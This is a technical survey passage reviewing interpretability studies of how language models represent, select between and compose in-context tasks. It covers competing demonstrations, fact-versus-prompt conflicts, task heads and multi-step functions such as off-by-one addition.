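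The map covers only two directions and assumes that the later head's response is proportional to the change in the earlier head. Either limitation could matter more in Qwen. The edit switched Qwen's answers as reliably as Gemma's, so the 5% figure probably reflects a poor approximation more than a weaker switch. Even in Gemma the result is narrow, because each map was tested on the prompt it came from. The improvement was also concentrated in the two facts that the questions ask about.

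In another experiment, the researchers changed one fact, the link from A to B, in the internal states before layer 12, without editing the task. This change affected the answer by 13 logits more in Gemma, and 36 more in Qwen, when the instruction made the link relevant than when the link was irrelevant. They then reset the states at the positions after the question, at layer 23 in Gemma and layer 32 in Qwen. This removed about half of the difference in Gemma and nearly all of it in Qwen. However, because the reset was at a later layer in Qwen, more of the relevant information may already have reached those positions.

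Even when the instruction stays the same, one head's effect on another can depend on the facts. Mohapatra and Bassett fine-tuned both models on questions such as whether two links are both present. They made the same change to the earlier head whether the second link was present or absent. When the second link was present, so that the first could decide the answer, the later head's mean squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen as when the second link was absent. After adjusting for random changes, they found the effect for both links in Qwen but for only one in Gemma. The response maps may therefore reflect both the task and which information matters at the moment.

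### When two requests are active

Swapping requests shows that an internal state can specify a task and that later layers will carry it out on material already in the prompt. But a successful swap removes the old request, so it can't show what happens when a model has two requests at once.

ORION required each prompt to have one right answer, which excluded prompts that ask for two things at once. A model that can exchange "city" for "character" might still blend the two, keep them separate, or drop one when a prompt asks for both.

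Some test stories contained added text that distracted the model into naming the wrong city. Replacing the model's internal request with one from a single clean prompt raised accuracy from 0% to 70.5% in Pythia-410m and from 15.5% to 97.5% in Pythia-12b. Variengien suspects that the distracting text creates a competing request, but the patch overwrites whatever request was there, so it provides little evidence about how requests compete.

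Another of their experiments comes closer to having two active requests. In Pythia-2.8b, they started with prompts that asked for the season of a story. Copying the residual stream from a prompt that asked for the character's name gave the name a probability of 0.69 and the season almost none. When they instead made every head attend to the story as it would if the prompt asked for the name, the name got only 0.14 and the season 0.06, so most of the probability went to other words.

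In the second version, the feed-forward blocks in late layers could still use the question about the season. Variengien and Winsor speculate that these blocks detected the mismatch and suppressed the name. If so, two conflicting requests can produce something other than a choice between their answers. But here a request conflicted with an artificial attention pattern, which may be unlike anything a prompt with two questions would cause.

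Sen Sharma and colleagues combined two requests more directly by adding together the queries for "is a fruit" and "is a vehicle". The heads then selected items that met either criterion, with a success rate of 65%. This shows that the two criteria can share one vector. But the result is a single broader request, whereas questions about a story's city and its main character have separate answers.

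Mohapatra and Bassett applied their edit only at full strength. A weaker version could test how a model handles two such questions. If the model blends the requests, applying the edit at half strength might bring Gemma's lead of 9.0 logits down to about zero, making both answers about equally likely. If it settles on one request, the lead on each prompt should stay high as the edit gets stronger and then reverse abruptly.

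## How models choose between competing tasks inside one prompt

A prompt can also make tasks compete without any edit to the model, for instance through conflicting demonstrations or a statement that contradicts a fact the model learned in training. Researchers have tracked this competition from layer to layer. Their results suggest that a model could select one task by strengthening it, suppressing the others, or giving more weight to the demonstrations that distinguish the tasks.

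### A stored fact against the prompt

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can complete this prompt by recalling "Apple" or by copying "Google" from the prompt. GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers, copied on 96% of 10,000 such prompts.

Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last position. The logits of both answers rose through the network, but the copied answer's logit became clearly higher only after the fifth layer. Attention heads contributed more to this difference than feed-forward blocks did.

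Some heads worked against the copied answer, and two heads in the last two layers accounted for about 70% of this opposition. Both attended to "Google" and lowered its logit, but they did little to raise the logit of "Apple". Multiplying their attention to "Google" by five raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to 50%.

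Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results on both models. They first removed many of the original prompts because GPT-2 had not learned the fact in nearly half of them. They also tried ending the prompt with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The table shows GPT-2's answers to 4,329 of these prompts.

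| Attention to the rival answer | Fact | Copied answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Multiplied by five in the two heads | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

The model gave the copied answer on 1,996 fewer prompts, but gave the fact on only 593 more. This would be expected if the heads suppress one word without promoting a replacement. The unchanged row also shows how much the wording matters. When the prompt repeated the sentence instead of asking a question, GPT-2 gave the fact only 5% of the time.

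The finding does not carry over well to Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model, where changing the most influential heads raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. The mechanism may be spread over more heads in that model, or the logit lens may have missed the important ones. Even in GPT-2, the intervention worked best on questions about products, whose names often include the company, as in "Honda Aviator". In most other subject areas, the copied answer still ranked above the factual one more than half the time.

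### One wrong demonstration among several

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) studies prompts in which one demonstration conflicts with the others. In its operator induction task, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication. A prompt might show 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, and then ask for 6 ? 3. Three demonstrations fit addition, so the intended answer is 9, but the corrupted third demonstration fits subtraction, which would give 3. A second task teaches made-up words for colours and objects, with one wrong translation among the demonstrations.

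The researchers tested two Qwen3 and two Llama-3 models with up to eight demonstrations. Corrupting a single demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and by as much as 58 points in operator induction. The size of the drop depended on the position of the corrupted demonstration, even though a demonstration is equally good evidence in any position.

When the corruption changed Qwen3-4B's answer from correct to wrong on operator induction, the wrong answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time. There are only two wrong operators, so guessing between them would match the corrupted rule about half the time.

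Matching the proportions in the prompt can't easily explain these errors. A model might treat the rule as drawn anew for each demonstration from three possible operators. After seven demonstrations of one operator and one of another, it should then give the majority rule a probability of (7 + 1) / (8 + 3), or about 0.73. The researchers always took the most probable token, so such a model would still follow the majority. But the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the errors could have arisen anywhere in that text.

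To examine the model's internal states, Jiao and colleagues changed the question so the model had to name the operator. They trained probes to detect whether any demonstration used a given operator. With one corrupted demonstration, the probes detected both operators, most prominently in the early and middle layers. The logit lens showed almost no probability for either operator's name until the late layers, where both rose together. In the last layer shown, the correct operator had an average probability of 0.39 and the corrupted one 0.22. Without corruption, these probabilities were 0.53 and 0.00.

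Jiao and colleagues conclude that the conflict arises in the early and middle layers and that the model resolves it in later ones. The probes are weak evidence that the model treats both rules as candidates for the query, because they only detect which operators the demonstrations use. A model could represent 7 ? 2 = 5 as a subtraction without treating subtraction as a candidate for the query. The late rise in the logit lens doesn't show when the model chooses a rule, because the model could choose one before it starts to prepare the rule's name as an output.

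The averages also don't show whether the model favors one rule on any given prompt. Average probabilities of 0.39 and 0.22 could mean that it splits probability between the rules on every prompt, or that it strongly favors addition on some prompts and subtraction on others. The probabilities for individual prompts would show which.

### Two kinds of head that let the wrong rule through

Jiao and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. They scored each head for each demonstration by

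vulnerability = attention to the demonstration × relative change in the head's output when the demonstration is wrong

Heads with high scores, called vulnerability heads, rely heavily on one position and react strongly to an error there. Most are in the early and middle layers.

An attention head's susceptibility is how much one wrong demonstration reduces its direct contribution to the correct rule's lead over the corrupted rule. Susceptible heads are mostly in late layers, but the measure is biased towards late heads. It passes each head's output through the model's output layer, and early heads are less likely to produce output in the format that layer uses.

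The researchers masked a few heads of each kind and measured accuracy on corrupted prompts for operator induction. The table gives the relative change in accuracy from masking eight heads.

| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +4.9% | +8.4% | −2.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.9% | +1.9% | −2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +11.1% | +4.3% | −2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.6% | +2.0% | −2.6% |

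The paper's headline gain of over 10% comes from the best of these results and from masking five susceptible heads in Qwen3-0.6B, which gave 10.3%. These are relative gains, so a rise in accuracy from 60% to 66% would count as 10%. The gains also vary a lot with the number of heads masked. Masking five vulnerability heads in Llama-3.2-3B, instead of eight, left accuracy unchanged. In Qwen3-4B, no setting raised accuracy by more than 2%.

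The heads contribute to the errors, but masking them corrects only a small share. The results fit a sequence in which early heads pass on the wrong evidence and late heads act on it. In Qwen3-4B, masking vulnerability heads lowered the susceptibility of the most susceptible late heads more than masking random heads did. The late heads also seem less task-specific. In that model, 10 of the 20 most susceptible heads were the same for operator induction and for the made-up words, compared with 4 of the 20 most vulnerable heads.

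### How demonstrations inform each other

Demonstrations may influence one another before the last position gathers information from them. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in Gemma-2 2B by cutting connections between positions. To cut a connection, they replaced the keys and values that one position supplies to another with those from a prompt of random words.

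In the simplest version of the network tested, each demonstration's answer could draw on its own input, and the last position could draw on those answers and the query. No information passed between demonstrations. With ten demonstrations, this version named capitals correctly 41% of the time, compared with 88% for the full model. Restoring the connections between neighbouring demonstrations raised accuracy to 80%. Those connections mainly carried the type of input and output, such as countries and cities. Replacing them with the same connections from another prompt about capitals didn't lower accuracy, so the particular countries didn't matter.

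Bakalova and colleagues then created a conflict between two tasks, giving a verb's past tense and copying the verb. English verbs such as "put" and "spread" don't change in the past tense, so they fit both tasks. Each prompt had seven demonstrations with such verbs and three with verbs that do change, which rule out copying. The full model gave the right past tense 95% of the time. When information could not pass between demonstrations, accuracy fell to 56%, and most of the errors were copies. Blocking it on ordinary past-tense prompts left accuracy at 93%, so this information matters much more when the demonstrations are ambiguous.

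The representations of the ambiguous demonstrations might pick up information from the clear ones that the task is the past tense, or the representations of the clear ones might change in a way that lets them override the rest. To test this, the researchers replaced what the last position received from one group of demonstrations with states from other prompts. They did this in a version of the network that kept enough connections to reach about 90% accuracy.

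| Demonstrations replaced | Source prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| The seven ambiguous ones | All ambiguous | 90% |
| The seven ambiguous ones | All clear | 94% |
| The three clear ones | All ambiguous | 2% |
| The three clear ones | All clear | 46% |

The choice therefore depends on the three clear demonstrations. The last row is the most surprising, because the replacement states came from prompts that demonstrated only the past tense. Apparently, the clear demonstrations must be processed alongside ambiguous ones to determine the choice. A mismatch between verbs probably doesn't explain this result, since replacing the ambiguous demonstrations did no harm.

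These patches changed both keys and values, so they don't show whether the clear demonstrations receive more attention or contribute different information. The function vector experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference is mainly in attention, which favours clear demonstrations more strongly when information can pass between demonstrations. Position doesn't explain this preference, because the researchers placed the clear demonstrations at different points in the prompt.

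Moving attention to the clear demonstrations raises their share of the function vector. This happens before the later layers use the vector to find an answer, so at least part of the choice between tasks happens earlier than the logit lens would suggest.

### Heads that name the task

Heads other than the function vector heads also carry task information. Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output at the last position and found heads whose ten most likely tokens include words that describe the task. One head in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives "cities" for prompts about capitals and "companies" for prompts about producers. Other heads give "opposite" and "reverse" for antonym prompts.

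The researchers call these lexical task heads. A head counts for a prompt if at least one of the ten tokens is on a list of words that describe the task, and it counts for the task if this happens on at least 10% of the prompts. These criteria are lenient, and the researchers chose the lists themselves, but lists written by three language models led to similar sets of heads. They found retrieval heads in the same way, but looked for the correct answer among the ten tokens instead.

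To test whether the lexical task heads guide the retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues intervened on prompts where the model had failed. They replaced the lexical task heads' outputs with averages from successful prompts, multiplied by increasing amounts. This repaired some failures. More retrieval heads then produced the correct answer, and they raised its logit by more. The averages came from prompts with many different answers, so they could supply the task but not the answer to a particular query.

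This is causal evidence that strengthening a task can make the model choose it, provided the amplification is neither too weak nor too strong. In a test on code, the researchers amplified heads that decode to "Python" while the model was completing a JavaScript function. In one example, the model continued in JavaScript at a multiplier of 1, switched to Python at 6 and only repeated the word "Python" at 10.

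The failures in these tests had various causes, and many did not involve a competing task. For "Bluesmobile", for example, the model sometimes answers "The Blues Brothers", the film the car appears in. This looks more like free association than the result of a competing task.

To study real competition between tasks, Yang and colleagues compared prompts with an ambiguous demonstration, such as "Hwasong-6: North Korea", to prompts with the same queries but a clear demonstration in its place, such as "Gmail: Google". In the ambiguous prompts, fewer heads represented the intended task (giving the producer), and they did so more weakly. The heads for the rival task (giving the country) became more active.

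The number lists gave a similar result. The model picked the even number for 94% of the clear prompts and none of the ambiguous ones. In the ambiguous prompts, the heads for "even" were less active and the heads for "first" were more active.

Accuracy depends only on the model's most probable answer, so a task can score 0% even when the model gives its answer substantial probability. For example, "even" would score 0% if the model gave "first" a probability of 0.6 and "even" 0.4 on every list. The heads for "even" are also hard to interpret, because they decode to words such as "pair", "two" and "duo", which describe any list of two numbers, whichever number the model picks.

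The evidence about competing tasks is largely correlational. Ambiguous demonstrations change both the heads' activity and the answer, but the researchers did not test whether the competing task's heads cause the wrong answer. One could test this directly by weakening the "country" heads in the Hwasong-6 prompts and checking whether the model answers "Dodge" again. Amplifying the "producer" heads on the same prompts would show whether this fix, which worked on failures in general, also works when another task competes.

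### Removing information about other tasks

*Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that demonstrations work mainly by removing information. Without demonstrations, a prompt such as "Donald Trump, label:" could call for a job, a gender or many other things, and the model may answer "President" when the user wanted "Male". In this account, the model's state at first contains information for all these tasks, and demonstrations filter out what the intended task doesn't need.

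They first built such a filter by hand. At the last position in one layer, they replaced the state h, a vector of 2,048 numbers in Llama-3.2-1B, with

h × W_enc × W_dec

The first matrix reduces the state to a few numbers and the second expands them again. The researchers trained only these two matrices and blocked later layers from attending to the rest of the prompt. On film reviews, accuracy was close to zero without the filter, and a filter that let through just two numbers greatly improved it.

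However, such a filter can add information as well as remove it. When the researchers changed the required answers from "positive" and "negative" to "A" and "B", retraining only the second matrix gave 84% accuracy, while retraining only the first gave 0%. The second matrix had evidently learned how to write the answer. The filter's success therefore shows that a few directions in the state contain the review's sentiment, but it doesn't show that the other directions prevented the model from answering.

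Cho and colleagues then used ordinary prompts with demonstrations to measure what share of the variation between states lies in the directions that a trained filter keeps. This share grew with the number of demonstrations, mainly in the middle and late layers, and closely followed accuracy.

The share of variation in a task's directions can grow because the task is strengthened or because other information is removed, and the measure can't distinguish the two. For example, if the variation is 1 unit in the task's directions and 9 units elsewhere, the share is 10%. Removing 8 of the 9 other units raises it to 50%, but so does increasing the task's own variation from 1 unit to 9.

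The researchers also looked for "denoising heads", which increase this share, and set those heads' outputs to zero. The table gives average accuracy over six classification datasets, with eight demonstrations in each prompt.

| Model | Demonstrations | All heads | Without denoising heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Chosen at random | 71.0% | 55.0% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | None with the query's label | 14.5% | 1.1% | 10.7% |
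| Llama-3-8B | Chosen at random | 77.6% | 72.1% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | None with the query's label | 21.7% | 7.5% | 18.9% |

These heads matter most when no demonstration contains the right label, because the model can't copy that label from the prompt. They attend mostly to the query, and few of them are induction heads. The ablation shows that they help the model classify, but it doesn't show whether they do so by removing information.

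Cho and colleagues found two limits to this account. An instruction such as "Please predict the sentiment of this text" raised accuracy but hardly changed their measures, so a model can select a task without this process. On the country-capitals task, no filter did better than leaving the state unchanged. They argue that a model can't discard information when every input has its own answer, because the answer still identifies the input.

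That argument applies to the country but not to the competing answers. To choose "Tokyo" over "Asia", a model must retain the country, Japan, but it could still discard the continent. The filter may have failed on capitals simply because a linear map can't retrieve a capital that the state doesn't yet contain.

### Telling the accounts apart

Strengthening, suppression and reweighting can all occur in the same forward pass. Reweighting affects which demonstrations shape the task state. Lexical task heads strengthen a task before the model retrieves an answer, and the heads that Ortu and colleagues found suppress an answer near the end of the pass.

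Reweighting could also cause much of the rest. A head's attention weights add up to one, so when a clear demonstration gains attention, other parts of the prompt lose it. If ambiguous demonstrations lose it, the intended task's signal grows and the rival's shrinks, and neither change needs a separate mechanism. The "country" heads could likewise be more active in an ambiguous prompt just because the demonstrations provide poorer evidence.

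The kind of suppression seen in GPT-2 probably applies to fewer prompts. The heads responsible attended to "Google" in the prompt and lowered that word's logit. The rival answer "America" isn't in the text of the Bluesmobile prompt, so such heads would have nothing to attend to. Any suppression there would have to act on the task or on a retrieved answer.

The gap between two answers' logits doesn't show whether an intervention strengthened one answer or suppressed the other. Suppose "Dodge" has a logit of 2, "America" has a logit of 3, and all other outputs combined have the same weight as one token with a logit of 2. The table shows two changes that each put "Dodge" ahead of "America" by 1.

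| Change | Dodge | America | Other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Raise "Dodge" by 2 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Lower "America" by 2 | 42% | 16% | 42% |

Suppression leaves much more probability for other outputs, as happened with GPT-2 in the question prompts. An experimenter should therefore record each logit separately and compare it with the logits of unrelated words, because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities.

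None of these studies compares the three accounts directly. An experimenter could do so by starting with a prompt that makes the model answer "America" and replacing one ambiguous demonstration with a clear one, so that the model answers "Dodge". The experimenter would then rerun the clear prompt, resetting one thing at a time to its value in the ambiguous run.

| What the experimenter resets | Expected result if it drives the choice |
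|---|---|
| Attention to each demonstration | "America" wins again, and the signals for both tasks return to their old levels |
| Signal for "producer" | The logit of "Dodge" falls, and that of "America" changes little |
| Signal for "country" | The logit of "America" rises, and that of "Dodge" changes little |

The same head can signal different tasks in different prompts, so the last two resets should change only the part of a head's output that carries the task in question. If resetting attention alone undid the whole switch, the changes in the two task signals would be consequences of reweighting. If it undid only part of the switch, the model would also have to be strengthening or suppressing a task in some other way. Repeating the resets with different starting layers would help show when the model makes its choice.

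## How models carry out tasks made of several steps

In a composite task, the answer is g(f(x)), the result of applying one function to the output of another. To turn "fast" into "Slow", for example, f gives the opposite, "slow", and g capitalises it. A model could do this in two steps, or it could have learned to go from "fast" to "Slow" directly, so a correct answer doesn't show which method it used. Todd and colleagues could assemble some composite tasks by arithmetic on function vectors, but that doesn't show how a model handles an ordinary prompt.

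### Off-by-one addition

A model is least likely to have memorised a composite task that people rarely write down. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where the model has to add the numbers and then add one more to get the expected answer, 7. They tested six models with 7 to 14 billion weights on numbers up to 999, and kept the correct answer out of the demonstrations so that the models could not copy it. All six models could do the task to some extent and improved with more demonstrations. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight demonstrations.

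To find the attention heads responsible for the off-by-one answers in Gemma-2 9B, Ye and colleagues paired each prompt with one that shows ordinary sums, "1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=". They then path-patched one head at a time from the ordinary run into the off-by-one run, targeting the output logits. A recovery of 100% would mean that the model favours 6 over 7 as strongly as it does for ordinary sums. Patching one head in layer 39 gave a recovery of 27%.

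Ten heads had a direct effect on the output of more than 2%. The researchers then made the inputs of these heads the target and worked backwards. They ended up with three groups, given here in the order in which information would flow through them:

1. **Previous-token heads.** At the answer to each demonstration, these heads attend to the equals sign just before it. The model has probably worked out the ordinary sum by then, so the heads can register that the text gives 3 where the model expected 2.
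2. **Function induction heads.** At the last equals sign, these heads attend to the answers in the demonstrations and bring the "+1" to the query.
3. **Consolidation heads.** These are in the last two layers and attend mainly to the current token and the start of the text. They seem to combine the information into a final answer.

The first two groups work together much as induction heads do, but they carry a function instead of copying a token from earlier in the text.

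Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with their outputs from the ordinary prompts. With 16 demonstrations, accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads made little difference. Removing the second step therefore left the first intact, which would be hard to explain if the model had learned a single mapping from "3+3" to 7. The replacement outputs came from runs where the ordinary sum was correct, so they may have favored that sum and slightly exaggerated the effect.

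Each head supplies only a piece of "+1". To see the pieces, the researchers used prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the model should repeat the number. They added the output of one head at a time, for the six heads and three others with weaker effects, and recorded how the logits of the ten digits changed. The table describes four of the nine heads.

| Head | Effect on the logits when the input is x |
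|---|---|
| Layer 39, head 7 | Raises x + 1 |
| Layer 32, head 1 | Raises digits greater than x |
| Layer 24, head 9 | Lowers x |
| Layer 28, head 6 | Lowers x − 1 |

If the input is 3, these four heads raise the score for 4, raise the scores for all numbers from 4 to 9, lower the score for 3 and lower the score for 2, which leaves 4 with the highest score. The outputs of all nine heads together produced the full "+1".

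The same six heads also matter in four other tasks: answering multiple-choice questions with the letter after the correct one (B instead of A), adding two instead of one, moving a letter two places along the alphabet, and adding in base 8. Replacing the heads' outputs greatly lowered accuracy on all four and brought back the answers to the ordinary versions of the tasks. Some accuracy remained on the multiple-choice and alphabet tasks, so other heads must contribute there.

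Base-8 addition shows how limited this mechanism is. In base 8, a sum needs a correction only when a column adds up to eight or more. Ye and colleagues tested three kinds of prompts, using 100 of each kind, and every prompt contained 32 demonstrations.

| Example | Ordinary answer | Base-8 answer | Correction needed | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | None | 93% |
| 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | Last digit | 14% |
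| 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | Both digits | 16% |

The model mostly gave the ordinary sum and occasionally corrected it. When the researchers replaced the six heads' outputs, the model never corrected it. The model can evidently learn to add two from demonstrations, but it struggles to learn when to do so. Deciding when to add two is arguably a third step.

Path patching also revealed the three groups in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral-7B, although the consolidation heads were weaker in Mistral. In Llama-2, the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, near the end of the network, while the function vector heads that Todd and colleagues found are all before layer 20. This fits with the second step happening late. The evidence has some gaps. The researchers found the groups using prompts with only four demonstrations, where Gemma was right 33% of the time, and the heads don't account for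 all of the behaviour.

### Subtasks at different depths

Off-by-one addition is a single task with an unusual second step. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for an order in which models carry out the steps of 15 two-step tasks, such as giving a word's opposite with a capital first letter or naming the capital of the last country in a list. They gave four models with 3 to 8 billion weights five demonstrations of each task, showing only inputs and final answers.

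In one experiment, researchers blocked all attention to the demonstrations from a certain layer onwards. Blocking it from the first layer leaves the model with no information about the task, while starting the block late enough doesn't hurt performance. The models often gave an intermediate answer, such as "slow", when the block started earlier, and the final answer, "Slow", when it started later. If a model had learned the composite task as a whole, moving the start of the block deeper should take it straight from failure to the final answer.

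So a model can have enough information to give opposites before it has enough to capitalise them. But the lower-case "slow" might just be the default, because most English words are in lower case and a model with only enough information to give an opposite would write it that way. The same applies to giving an opposite in Spanish, where a model that does not yet have information about the language would probably answer in English. A stronger test would use two subtasks, neither of which has a default.

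In a second experiment, the researchers averaged the residual stream at the last position over 100 composite prompts and inserted this average into demonstration-free prompts for one of the subtasks. The table shows what share of the accuracy gain from demonstrations this patch restored in Llama-3.1-8B, using the best layer for each subtask.

| Composite task | First subtask | Second subtask |
|---|---|---|
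| Opposite, then capitalise | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Capital city, then lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Opposite, then Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Last item of a list, then capital city | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Adjective in a list, then opposite | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Last item of a list, then first letter | 0.29 | 1.01 |

The average is 0.66. The subtask itself mattered more than whether it came first or second. Opposites and capital cities transferred well in either position, while picking an item from a list transferred poorly.

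The 0.92 in the first row is the most informative figure because the model had to write "slow" and not "Slow" to count as correct on the opposites task. At some layer, the inserted state must therefore have carried the first subtask without making the model perform the second. The best layer could differ between subtasks, so the results don't show that a single state carried both.

These experiments concern when the model learns each rule from the demonstrations. To see when it applies the rules, the researchers used the logit lens. When the model had to name a capital city in lower case, the score of the ordinary spelling rose in the middle layers, and the lower-case spelling overtook it a few layers later. This pattern is consistent with the model first finding the city and then converting its name to lower case.

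They also tried blocking on 69 realistic prompts with constraints on content, format and style. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, format scores rose sharply only when the block started at around layers 17 to 20, while the other scores rose gradually. This is weaker evidence for a chain of steps, because the model doesn't need to satisfy a style constraint before a format one. It may use different instructions at different layers.

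### Answers that skip the intermediate result

Earlier work had suggested that models follow such a chain only some of the time. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, gave Llama 2 models prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer is Stevie Wonder, whose mother was called Lula. They tested the two steps separately:

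- **First step:** They changed the song in the prompt from "Thriller" to "Superstition" and used the logit lens to check whether "Stevie" became more likely at the end of the description. In the best layer, changes of this kind had the expected effect in 71% of cases for the 7B model and 78% for the 70B model.
- **Second step:** They nudged an internal state towards "Stevie" and checked whether the model's answer became more like its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". In the best layer, this happened in 64% of cases for the 7B model and 61% for the 70B model.

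By chance, each test would succeed 50% of the time, and both would succeed together 25% of the time. In the 7B model, both succeeded together in at most 46% of cases. The averages combine kinds of question with very different results, and some kinds showed both steps most of the time. The tests also count even a tiny change in the right direction as a success, so they don't measure how much the answer depends on the intermediate result.

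A model may answer such a question correctly without working through the steps if the song and the mother's name appeared together in its training text. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) presents a test designed to rule this out. One of its questions asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, and a model might answer "United States" only because it has often seen that phrase near the actor's name. When such shortcuts were absent and the models knew both facts, the best models combined them about 80% of the time if the intermediate result was a country, but only 5% of the time if it was a year.

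In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied what happens inside models that answer such questions correctly. They first measured how often a model can do both steps separately but not together. On four tasks, this gap fell from 72% in the 1B version of Llama 3 to 39% in the 405B version, with no improvement between 70B and 405B. Written reasoning helped. The gap was 18% for o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, and 49% for GPT-4o, which doesn't. All of these models are now old.

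They then applied the logit lens to Llama 3 3B on cases where the model got each of the two steps and the combined task right. When the model was asked for the opposite of a word in Spanish, the English opposite clearly appeared before the Spanish one. When it was asked for the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared. Results could differ even between tasks with the same structure, such as adding 10 then doubling and adding 100 then doubling.

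Khandelwal and Pavlick scored each example by 1 divided by the best rank that an intermediate result reached in any layer, so a score of 0.5 means that it was at best the second most likely token. Most examples scored clearly low or high, with 82% either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The score was only weakly related to accuracy, so models can apparently get answers right whether or not an intermediate result ranks high in some layer.

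The geometry of the model's word vectors predicted which tasks would show an intermediate result. For each task, the researchers looked for one fixed vector v that leads from the input to the answer:

output vector of the answer ≈ input vector of x + v

The trace of the intermediate result was weaker in tasks where a single shift worked better for getting from the input to the final answer (r² = 0.65 across tasks). Four other models gave similar results. The proposed explanation is that if one shift takes the model from any film to its director's birth year, the model doesn't have to identify the director first.

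The correlation covers only about a dozen tasks and may have another explanation. The vectors for years are probably similar to one another, so a shift that leads from any film to "some year in the twentieth century" could score well without containing anything about the director. Comparing the fit with that of always predicting the task's average answer would show how much the input contributes.

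### Swapping the intermediate result

The logit lens can't settle whether a model uses an intermediate result, because a result can appear there without being used, or be used without appearing. A better test is to swap the intermediate results between two prompts with different second steps. If the swap succeeds, the model should give an answer that neither prompt would normally produce, as with request-patching.

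Khandelwal and Pavlick inserted states from prompts that ask for opposites in German into prompts that ask for opposites in Spanish. A state that carries only the opposite should make the model translate that word into Spanish. On their measure, the original answer lost 0.95, the expected new Spanish answer gained 0.20, and the German answer gained 0.24. The gain in Spanish is evidence that the state carried the opposite, but the gain in German means that it also carried the target language or the finished German word. For the two tasks about the companies behind products, the swap had larger effects on examples with a visible intermediate result than without one.

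Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues (2026) report the clearest result of this kind in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*. They gave Gemma-2-27B prompts such as "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Mumbai, New Delhi. Shanghai,", where the model has to find the city's country, which the prompt never mentions, and then name the capital. In other prompts, the answer is the country's telephone code, or the starting point is a university or landmark instead of a city.

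They then swapped the outputs of single pairs of heads between prompts of different kinds. In one example, the donor prompt asks for the telephone code for Oshawa, a city in Canada, and the recipient prompt asks for the capital of the country Florence is in. When they swapped the outputs of one pair of heads in layer 24, the model gave a high probability to "Ottawa", although the donor's answer is a number and the recipient's is Rome. So the pair must have carried something that identifies Canada.

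Hong and colleagues tested this at scale with donor prompts that go from universities to telephone codes and recipient prompts that go from cities to capitals. Swapping the one pair put the expected new capital among the ten most likely answers at least 73% of the time and in first place more than 40%. Before the swap, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

Perhaps the heads carry several facts about Canada, including its capital, rather than a single signal for the country. Even then, the model would have identified the country before choosing which fact to give. The swap often failed to make the new answer the model's top prediction, which suggests that other components also carry the country or that some answers don't depend on it.

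These heads mattered much less when the prompt had few demonstrations. After the swap, roughly 70% of the new answers ranked in the top ten with 20 demonstrations, but only in roughly the top thousand with two. Yet the heads' outputs already differed noticeably by country with few demonstrations, so the model seems to identify the country before it has inferred from the prompt how to use it. Gemma-2-2B, which was much less accurate, had weaker and noisier versions of these heads.

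A second set of heads, mostly deeper in the network, responded to whether the prompt asked for capitals or telephone codes. This fits the idea that the model processes the country first and the requested fact second, but most of the evidence shown for these heads is that their outputs are similar on prompts with the same kind of answer.

In another experiment, the researchers trained tiny two-layer transformers on tasks that each add a fixed number k. The task vectors for different values of k lay almost exactly on a straight line, in order of k. When the researchers mixed the vectors for the smallest and largest k, the models mostly added a number in between. For example, if k runs from 1 to 10, a mixture of two parts "add 1" and one part "add 10" should make the model add 4.

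By contrast, when Xiong and colleagues averaged the vectors for two copying tasks in Llama-3 8B, both tasks' answers became likely. The average of two task vectors can therefore represent both tasks or a third one. If the tasks form a scale, as adding 1, 4, 7 and 10 do, the point halfway between two of them can itself be a task.

### Steps that run in parallel

Some parts of a task don't depend on each other, so a model can work on them at the same time. The nine heads that make up "+1" are a small example. Addition is a larger example, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes the model as combining lookup tables of memorised facts with separate pathways that estimate the size of the answer.

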